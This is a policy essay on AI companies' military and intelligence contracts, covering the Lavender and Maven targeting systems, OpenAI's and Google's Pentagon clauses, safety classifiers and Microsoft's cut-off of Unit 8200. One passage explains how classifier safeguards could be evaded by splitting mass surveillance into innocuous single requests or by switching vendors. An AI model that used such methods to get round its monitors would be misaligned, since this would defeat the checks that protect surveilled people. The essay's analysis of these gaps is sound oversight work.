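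In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers on the use of a program called Lavender to mark people as militants in the war in Gaza. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the program was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists. If the officers' account is true, a person approved every strike, but the approval did little to catch the program's mistakes.

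Evidence on the American side is thinner. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are probably out of date, and Minab was not a failure to recognise an object. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm, and reported that harm rose after the military introduced it. The number of American strikes there and the rules for them were changing at the same time, so the software may not explain the rise.

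Mistakes like Minab also happened without such software. Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that American strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians there in 2021. Larry Lewis, who advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. If 1 percent of 13,000 proposed targets were actually civilian sites, reviewers who caught nine in ten of those 130 would approve 13 by mistake, and reviewers who caught half would approve 65. A slower campaign with the same error rates would make fewer mistakes because it would strike fewer places.

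Reviewers of the Minab target needed a second source, such as a recent image or a public map, and time to consult it. If they had only the old record, an officer who spent an hour rereading it would still have seen a military base.

### Where the restrictions stop

Amodei discussed the strike in a Bloomberg interview in June. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said the use had not broken the company's rules, because "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that no one can know whether the principle was obeyed without knowing how the model was used.

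The objection is partly right. Amodei could reasonably infer from Maven's design that an officer had approved the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a person made the final decision. But Amodei could not know whether that officer had checked anything. Anthropic's restriction didn't require a check, since it applies only when no person makes the decision. Its wording suited Amodei's concern about reliability but does not address the risk that a person will approve whatever the software proposes.

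A contract could regulate the quality of the human decision instead, though some terms would have helped more than others.

| Possible term | Effect in Minab |
|---|---|
| A person makes the final decision | None, since a person apparently did |
| The use must be lawful | Unclear until the Pentagon publishes its findings, and perhaps afterwards |
| A person spends a minimum time on each target | Probably none if the person saw only the old record |
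| A person checks each target against a recent, independent source | Would probably have revealed the school |

The last term is stricter than the law, which requires what is feasible but sets no fixed procedure. It would need an exception for missiles in flight and other urgent threats, and officials might call it another attempt by a company to run military operations. They would have less reason to object if the same check were built into the software. Maven could show the age of each record beside the target and leave a site unranked until someone had compared it with a new image. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore don't get them.

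Palantir is better placed than Anthropic to add these checks, because it controls what the officer sees on the screen. Anthropic could make them a condition of supplying the next version of Claude, but it would have to rely on Palantir or the Pentagon to confirm that officers were not clicking past the warnings.

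## The agreements OpenAI and other developers signed

On February 27, 2026, the day Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI for classified work. OpenAI announced three "red lines", under which its models would not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scoring. The first two match restrictions the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic. But the contract clauses that OpenAI published are much narrower than its red lines, which probably explains why the Pentagon agreed to them.

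### What the public can read

OpenAI published two paragraphs of its Pentagon contract on February 28 and two more sentences on March 2. The Intercept sued for the rest and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, about the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an OpenAI amendment, dated February 27, in which the Pentagon blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. That section may contain the terms that matter most. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but the government had not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks.

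Any reading of OpenAI's contract is therefore provisional. An unpublished clause could define a key term, or settle which clause prevails when two conflict.

### The February clauses

The published text first lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and most of its own protocols, so these qualifications limit it very little and the clause effectively allows any lawful use.

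The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No American law requires human control of such weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. The drone swarm that destroys any armoured vehicle it finds would therefore comply with the clause once senior officials had approved it. OpenAI's red line has no such condition. Its spokesman didn't mention one either when he told Biddle in September that the signed agreement allows no use of the technology to direct autonomous weapons systems.

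Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions bars the system from taking over a decision only if the same laws and policies already require a person to approve it.

For intelligence work, the contract requires any handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but the words "unconstrained" and "private" weaken that limit. Monitoring under any set of rules is arguably constrained, as the NSA's phone-records programme was by the surveillance court's orders. And since the Pentagon's intelligence manual treats anything the public can buy as publicly available, a government lawyer could argue that purchased location records are not private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology,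 a digital rights group, also told Fortune (2026) that bulk purchases are a gap in the law.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, described the wording as "language that's designed to allow optionality for leadership" (quoted in Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*).

The list of laws has one use, which is to make a breach of those laws a breach of contract, so OpenAI could object without having to show a court that the surveillance had injured it. But the government usually has a legal argument for what it does. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, said that every intelligence scandal of the past 30 years came with a legal memo claiming compliance with these same authorities.

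### The March addition

The February text caused a backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and many people deleted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and on March 2 the company announced two more sentences for the agreement.

One clause provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or nationals. The other clause records that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

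The reference to purchased data is the most important change. An Army analyst might want an OpenAI model to read purchased posts by a million Americans and list the people who sympathise with a foreign movement. The law probably allows this if the purchase and its purpose are lawful, and so did the February clauses. The March wording appears to prohibit it as deliberate monitoring with commercially acquired information. On this point OpenAI obtained something close to what Anthropic had asked for.

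The ban may be weaker than it looks, according to Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, she writes that its opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", could either reinforce the ban or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She finds the narrower reading more plausible because the whole agreement defines its limits by reference to laws that the Pentagon interprets.

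The wording about purchased data is a good reason to doubt that reading. The government considers such purchases legal, so if the ban covered only illegal surveillance, the reference to them would have almost no effect. Courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every part of a contract some effect. The Pentagon could reply that the reference still covers purchases that break some other rule, such as the one against collecting data solely to monitor protected speech.

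Tillipman is also concerned about the word "intentionally", because the public text of the contract does not define "domestic surveillance". Listing American sympathisers is plainly intentional. If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign officer's contacts and the map includes 40 Americans, the Pentagon would call their inclusion incidental. A harder case is a request to find foreign agents among a million posts that the analyst knows are mostly by Americans. The Pentagon could argue that it intended to watch only the foreigners, an argument similar to the NSA's justification for collecting everyone's call records. Tillipman thinks the contract needs either a definition that covers foreseeable incidental results or procedures for handling them.

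Critics have also objected to the phrase "the Department understands", since "this clause prohibits" would be more direct. But the phrase may help OpenAI, because courts settling a dispute over a contract's meaning look for evidence of what both parties understood, and the Pentagon has put its understanding in writing.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. If the Pentagon honors this exclusion, it keeps OpenAI's models out of much of the surveillance that worries critics. The exclusion presumably covers the DIA, which has bought phone location data. But it does not appear in the sentences that OpenAI published, and the announcement does not mention the intelligence staff of combatant commands.

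The exclusion may also be easy to reverse. OpenAI said any services to those agencies would require a new agreement, whereas Altman referred to "a follow-on modification", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The March wording was itself a modification, and the two sides agreed on it within days.

### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI said publicly that the Pentagon's use of its models must meet today's standards even if the government later changes its laws or policies. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company had insisted on writing the relevant laws into the contract for this reason.

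Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording does not fix the law as of a particular date. In a contract, "lawful" normally refers to the law at the time someone acts. Parties who want to fix the law at an earlier date write a "freezing clause", which is common in international investment agreements but very rare in government procurement. OpenAI has not published one. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with this interpretation. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI saw the requirement that the Pentagon follow its own policies as the only real restriction beyond obeying the law, and the Pentagon can change those policies whenever it wants.

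Howard and Versweyveld also argue that the government could not bind itself in this way even if it tried. Two of the six Supreme Court cases they cite come closest to OpenAI's situation:

- In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court held that the railroad no longer had to honour them.
- In the 1980s regulators promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress then abolished the rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held that the promise did not stop Congress from changing the law.

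These cases weaken OpenAI's position less than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. In *Mottley*, the new law made it illegal to keep the promise, whereas OpenAI is concerned that the Pentagon will loosen a rule. If that happened, the Pentagon could still legally keep a promise to test weapons more thoroughly than the new directive required. In *Winstar*, the Court held the government liable for breaking its promise to the savings banks. A government contract can therefore make the government pay for a change in the rules, even though it cannot prevent the change.

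The government can also invoke the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it does not owe damages when a law or policy for the general public happens to interfere with one of its contracts. This defence would probably be weaker if the Pentagon had rewritten its own weapons policy, since that would look more like a party to the contract excusing itself from a promise than a rule for the public.

So the outcome depends mainly on the wording. The years attached to FISA (1978) and the National Security Act (1947) identify the acts, and nobody would take them to mean the unamended texts. Only Directive 3000.09 has a date that identifies a particular version, January 25, 2023. The contract cites it for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". Howard and Versweyveld read this sentence as describing current policy without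 creating a duty, but the word "must" and the date give OpenAI a reasonable argument that it does create one.

Even if OpenAI is right, that sentence preserves only the testing, not the senior reviews or human judgment. The clause barring some autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, so it would probably follow whatever the Pentagon adopts in the rewrite President Trump ordered in June.

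Mulligan says OpenAI meant the law as it stood on the day of signing. A court would give that statement little weight unless the Pentagon had shared that intention, because one side's private understanding does not change a contract. Courts sometimes interpret ambiguous words against the party that wrote them. That could help OpenAI with "all lawful uses", which Mulligan says the Pentagon proposed, but not with the March sentences, which the two sides wrote together.

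If OpenAI won such a case, the usual remedy would be money, but the company would struggle to show how much it had lost when the Pentagon used its model for something the contract prohibited.

### Whether cloud hosting rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone. The company argues that the Pentagon therefore could not use its technology to build a fully autonomous weapon, which would need a model on board. Altman said that the agreement itself limits the models to "cloud networks", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

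This would stop some weapons. The commander's swarm flies where the enemy jams radio links, so a model in a distant data centre could not guide it. Shooting down a missile might also leave too little time to send video to a data centre and wait for an answer.

But Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot does. If the link held, a model in a data centre could examine the drones' video, choose the vehicles and order the strikes. Glover reports that an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the work leading to a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, already happens in the cloud. Maven's target lists are an example, although an officer approves each target.

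Cloud hosting does not hinder mass surveillance, because analysing millions of records requires a data centre anyway. It might still help by letting the developer monitor what the customer does, but that depends on who controls the safeguards.

### Who controls the safeguards

OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the set of technical safeguards around its models. These include classifiers, which OpenAI says it can update and use to verify independently that nobody has crossed its red lines. It has also promised that employees with security clearances will be "in the loop".

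If this is accurate, OpenAI has a kind of control that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic built some refusals into Claude, but it could not read the Pentagon's prompts or add new blocks once the model was on the department's systems, so its two contractual restrictions depended largely on the customer's honesty. A classifier that blocked requests to rank Americans by loyalty would work however a government lawyer interpreted the word "intentionally". Mulligan argued that such controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses". She said the Pentagon never asked OpenAI to change how its models behave, and told the company it could build in any refusals it liked as long as it did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy.

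The evidence for the Pentagon's position is mixed. Hegseth's January memo told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that Tillipman thinks could cover technical safeguards. She asks which provision would prevail if the safety stack blocked a use that the any-lawful-use clause allowed, and no published clause specifies this. In March, Altman told his staff he hoped that OpenAI would have the best models and that the government would therefore work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that the company relies on bargaining power.

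Documents released in September added to the doubts. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a version of the contract labelled P00003. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day. OpenAI says that the clause came from an early Pentagon draft, and that it rejected the wording and the final agreement does not include it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause.

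Their explanation is plausible, but the government's handling of the request makes it hard to check. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the clause was in the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after the reporter contacted OpenAI. The two denials are consistent with each other. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the final text.

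OpenAI's employees may also see less than "in the loop" implies. The February 27 amendment lets the Pentagon send the company's engineers to combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings" to help government staff set up and use the system. An engineer there might notice a misuse without having the authority to stop it. A national security lawyer whom Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the Pentagon would include OpenAI staff in sensitive work. In its July principles, OpenAI accepts limits on what it can see in highly sensitive environments.

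Classifiers also have a technical limit. They could easily flag a request to list the dissidents in a dataset. But if the Army analyst's software sent one person's posts at a time and asked whether that person supported a foreign group, each request would look like ordinary text analysis. Nothing in it would show that the writer was American or that the Army had bought the posts. A monitor that looked for patterns across many requests could detect a million similar questions, if OpenAI could see the whole account.

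OpenAI chose technical safeguards as its main protection. Trump's June memorandum against company control of AI systems and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling on Claude's built-in refusals have since made those safeguards less secure. The court's reasoning could apply to them if they blocked something the Pentagon wanted.

### Whether OpenAI could end the contract

OpenAI said it could terminate the agreement if the government breached it, "as with any contract". Government contracts differ in this respect. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, the government can order changes and end a contract whenever it finds this convenient. A supplier that objects must usually keep working and claim compensation later, in a process that can take years.

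OpenAI's deal for classified networks is probably an "other transaction" rather than a contract of this standard type. Other transactions are flexible agreements for prototypes, and the main procurement rules do not cover them. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was one, and OpenAI's deal expands a prototype agreement from the same period. Tillipman explains that the usual disputes process does not apply to such agreements, and that a supplier has only the termination rights it negotiated. OpenAI has not published the termination terms of its contract.

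Even a clear right to terminate would have limited use. The company could withdraw its model only after discovering a breach. It would also have to be confident that a court would agree with its reading of vague wording, since a supplier that wrongly terminates a contract can owe damages. The Pentagon might also keep using the model anyway. According to the Washington Post, if Anthropic ordered the military to stop using Claude, the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep the model until it had a replacement.

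### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. It is unclear whether the Pentagon did, because no other supplier has published any part of its agreement for classified work.

Google's agreement is the best known, although nearly all the information about it comes from one report in April by the technology news site The Information. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarises that report, which described a licence for "any lawful government purpose". Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* adds that the agreement apparently limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over how the government uses the models and requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters at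 the government's request.

That last term is the main reported difference from OpenAI's agreement. If the reports are right, Google's agreement has the stated limits but not the technical control that might enforce them. A source confirmed the "all lawful use" wording to Axios, whose *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also quotes Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, dismissing the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company was committed to the "consensus" that AI should not be used for these purposes without appropriate human oversight, but this statement of principle does not establish what the contract requires. More than 560 employees had asked Google's chief executive to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

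xAI had reached its own agreement in February, a few days before OpenAI's. Altman expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Fortune (2026) reported in May that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to OpenAI's and Google's. Nobody has reported any usage restriction in those four agreements.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI on classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The first seven were OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. The Pentagon disclosed little beyond the companies' agreement to "lawful operational use".

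In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Hegseth for the full texts. Warren (2026) asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February 28. The last question matters because the clauses OpenAI published may no longer be in force.

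Several of these companies sell cloud services and host other developers' models. When a model reaches the Pentagon through a host or a contractor such as Palantir, the terms between those companies may matter more than the developer's own agreement with the Pentagon. In 2023, for example, the military had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

### The proposed clause for civilian agencies

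The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases in March. The full draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is public and goes further than any published military text. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request "based on the Contractor's or Service Provider's discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting usage policy from the supplier.

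The draft would also have made it harder for suppliers to notice an agency's misuse. It required "eyes off" handling of government data, so that a supplier's staff could look at prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. There is a good reason for this rule, since it protects citizens' records from the supplier's employees.

The draft left some room for restrictions. It did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so refusals that came from a model's training would probably have remained, though a separate filter might not have. An agency and a supplier could also agree to change the licence terms for a particular order.

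A clause like this could have mattered as much as the Pentagon's. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for instance, buys location data and does not have to follow the intelligence agencies' framework for such purchases. If the agency had bought a model under the March draft, it could have used the model to analyze that data for any purpose its lawyers considered lawful, and the developer's ban on tracking people would have had no effect.

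After strong objections from industry, the GSA published a revised clause on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new text drops the any-lawful-purpose licence. The government could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. This restricts the government, but the agency writes the scope of work, so it could include analysing purchased data in its order. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reviewed it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and the comment period ran into August.

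### What each text adds to the law

| Text | How the public knows it | What it adds to the law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's February clauses | OpenAI published them | Very little, except perhaps a lasting duty to test AI used in weapons |
| OpenAI's March sentences | OpenAI published them | Probably a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, even with purchased data |
| OpenAI's control of its safeguards | OpenAI's description; the Pentagon redacted the oversight section | Could block lawful uses, if the contract protects it |
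| Google's agreement | Press reports, mostly from one source | Stated limits that Google apparently can't enforce |
| xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon | Press reports of similar terms | Nothing known |
| Reflection and Oracle | The Pentagon's announcement | Nothing known |
| GSA's March draft | GSA published it | Nothing; it would have overridden suppliers' own limits |
| GSA's June revision | GSA published it | Limits use to the scope of the contract |

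The Pentagon can also choose among these suppliers for a given task. On August 31 it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the AI portal that already offered its staff Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). If the classified networks offer a similar choice, the Army analyst whose request OpenAI's classifier blocked could send the same million posts to another company's model. The only drawback would be any difference in quality between the two models, which is probably small for sorting short posts.

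## A supplier that enforced its terms: Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services it supplied to Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence supporting press reports that Unit 8200, the army's eavesdropping branch, was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could act because the unit's data was on Microsoft's own computers, whereas the Pentagon ran Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach. Abraham (2025), one of the journalists who exposed the surveillance, knows of no earlier case in the Gaza war of a major American technology company withdrawing a product from the Israeli army.

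### Two reviews, two answers

The first review followed reports in January 2025 that dozens of Israeli army units relied on Microsoft and had bought far more of its AI services at the height of the bombing of Gaza. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza, and none that the ministry had broken its terms. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

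On August 6 the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets published a much more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200 put recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and the unit told the company that it wanted to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure. Its own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure, it aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

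By July 2025 the Israeli military was storing about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough space for some 200 million hours of recorded calls. The leaked documents did not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza and to find pretexts for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

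Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the *Guardian*'s story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had followed the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026. Covington's findings had not changed by then.

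### What Microsoft could check

Microsoft and Covington read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. How much they could learn from Microsoft's records depended on where the ministry did its work.

| Where the ministry's work ran | What Microsoft could see without opening files | Whether Microsoft could stop it |
|---|---|---|
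| Azure storage | The amount of data and its location | Yes |
| Azure AI services, such as translation | Which services the ministry used, and how much | Yes |
| Microsoft software on the army's own servers | Almost nothing | Only by withholding updates and support |
| Other companies' clouds | Nothing | No |

Much of the evidence found in the second review probably existed during the first. The main difference was that the investigators now had a precise allegation to test. Smith thanked the *Guardian* because its sources had information that Microsoft could not see under its privacy promises to customers.

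Some Microsoft staff may have known more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 that the company's Israeli executives were not supposed to learn what the unit was storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that several employees who managed the unit's projects were veterans or reservists of the unit. The inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business was leaving, and Israeli media linked his departure to breaches of the company's ethics code. Microsoft's summary does not mention this.

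Refusing to read customers' files is a reasonable rule, since a cloud company that searched them for misuse would be spying on hospitals and banks. But Microsoft could have asked questions based on the volume of use alone. If calls last three minutes on average, a million calls an hour produce 50,000 hours of audio every hour. If the unit had sent 1% of that to a Microsoft transcription service, the company would have billed an intelligence agency for 500 hours of speech every hour.

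Microsoft's new measures rely more on people than on such alerts. The company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' foreign security clearances, and a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. It will also re-examine what triggers extra checks. Those triggers could include unusual volumes, but the summary doesn't mention them.

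### Whether the law already forbade the surveillance

Israeli law protects Israelis from surveillance much better than it protects Palestinians in the occupied territories. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 refused to take part in operations against Palestinians, citing this difference as one reason. The army told +972 that it follows international law in countering terrorism. The law of occupation allows an army to take necessary security measures, but recording almost everyone's calls is hard to justify as necessary. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans arbitrary interference with privacy, but Israel denies that the treaty applies in the territories. The International Court of Justice rejected that position in a non-binding opinion in 2004.

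Palestinians can petition Israel's Supreme Court, but they would have to know about a programme to challenge it. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, adds that courts in many democracies, including Israel, tend to defer to the government on national security. He also doubts that the security services would restrain themselves after failing to foresee the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

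European data-protection law offered another route, because the recordings were in the Netherlands. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that process personal data through their European operations, even if the people concerned live elsewhere. But it places most duties on the "controller", who decides why and how to use the data. Unit 8200 was the controller here, and a Dutch regulator could hardly compel it. Microsoft was more likely a "processor", which handles data on a customer's instructions. Processors must keep data secure, follow rules on transfers abroad and warn a customer whose instructions break the law. It is unclear whether they must also refuse a foreign intelligence agency.

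The EU treaties leave national security to member states, but that probably would not have protected Israel. In a 2020 case about American surveillance, the EU's Court of Justice held that this principle concerns only member states.

In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that France and Germany required large companies to look for human rights violations in their supply chains, and that courts there might order companies to restrict services to Israel. It noted that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Unit 8200 went ahead anyway. When Microsoft later acted, it cited its own terms, not an order from a court or regulator.

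The EU AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, adds almost nothing here. It excludes AI systems to the extent that governments or private companies supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU lawmakers explain in the preamble that international law is the better framework for military AI and that national security belongs to the member states. If Microsoft also sells a translation tool to civilians, the Act still covers the tool as a commercial product, but not the army's use of it for intelligence. The Act would not cover storing recordings in any case, because storage is not AI.

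European regulators may clarify what a cloud host must do. On December 7, 2026, two campaign groups, the Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch data-protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an Israeli military app that Palestinians use to apply for permits to travel, work or get medical care. According to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026), the app collects fingerprints, photographs and locations, and Amnesty International's technologists traced its traffic to Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Ekō had joined a similar complaint in Ireland in 2025. Serious breaches of the GDPR can cost a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

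The Israeli agency that runs the app calls it voluntary and says people can get the same services in other ways. Microsoft promised to investigate and to answer regulators' questions. It may also have to decide whether a permit app counts as "mass surveillance", which could be difficult because people submit the data themselves, even if they have little practical choice.

### What the private term added

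Microsoft's ban did not depend on any of this law. In May the company described its terms as banning harm to individuals and anything that affects them "in any way that is prohibited by law". If that had been the only limit, Microsoft might have had to argue that Israel's surveillance was illegal, and under whose law. In August it relied instead on a ban on mass surveillance of civilians. That ban applies even if Israeli lawyers consider the surveillance legal, and Israel's government cannot change it as it can the rules for Unit 8200.

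Even so, the ban had no effect for about three years because nobody enforced it. Leaked documents and intelligence sources exposed the breach, which neither the contract nor the first review had done. Microsoft was also under pressure from protesting employees and from 60 investors who had asked it to examine how it monitors customers' misuse of AI.

Microsoft kept supplying the ministry with software, cloud storage and translation, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups called on it to suspend all business that contributes to serious abuses. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that Microsoft need not stop its other Israeli business unless that business risks complicity in international crimes. This narrower approach is more proportionate to the breach, but it depends on Microsoft knowing what its remaining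 customers do.

Microsoft's decision probably did not end the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cut-off. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the recordings at up to 8,000 terabytes. Sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, but neither Amazon nor the army has confirmed this. Military officials said the unit had backed up its data and lost nothing, according to Fabian's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

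The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* said instead that losing the storage could harm Israel's security. But storage is easy to replace. The 8,000 terabytes would fit on 400 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, or 1,200 with three copies, and one source told +972 that buying servers would have been cheaper than using Microsoft. The AI services and the engineers who had adapted Azure for the unit would have been harder to replace.

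Amazon may also be unable to do what Microsoft did. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Leaked documents described in a +972 investigation, which The Wire republished, indicate that the contract bars both companies from suspending Israel's access, even if their policies change or Israel breaks their terms.

Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* also describes a reported system of coded payments that the companies would use to secretly tell Israel when a foreign country had obtained its data. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. Microsoft bid for the same contract and, according to the *Guardian*, lost partly because it refused some of Israel's terms. A customer that expects its plans to conflict with a usage policy can choose suppliers that give up the right to enforce one.

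### Google's withdrawal from Maven

Google's experience with the Pentagon shows what can happen in the years after a supplier refuses. In 2017 Google began supplying image-recognition software for Project Maven, which then only analysed drone footage. After the work became public in 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year.

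Maven continued without Google, with Palantir as its main builder. In 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system. Google's departure may have slowed the project at first, but there is no public measure of any delay. The withdrawal was also incomplete. The Intercept reported in 2019 that a Google executive had told staff the contractor taking over could still run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud.

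Other refusals have had similar results.

| Refusal | What the customer did next |
|---|---|
| In 2018, Google dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of its AI principles | The Pentagon chose Microsoft, later cancelled the contract, and in 2022 included Google among four companies in its replacement |
| In 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft ended, paused or ruled out sales of facial recognition to American police | Police forces kept using specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI |
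| In 2025, Microsoft disabled services to Israel's defence ministry | Unit 8200 had already moved its recordings, reportedly with Amazon as the next host |
| In 2026, Anthropic refused an any-lawful-use clause | The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI on the day of the deadline |

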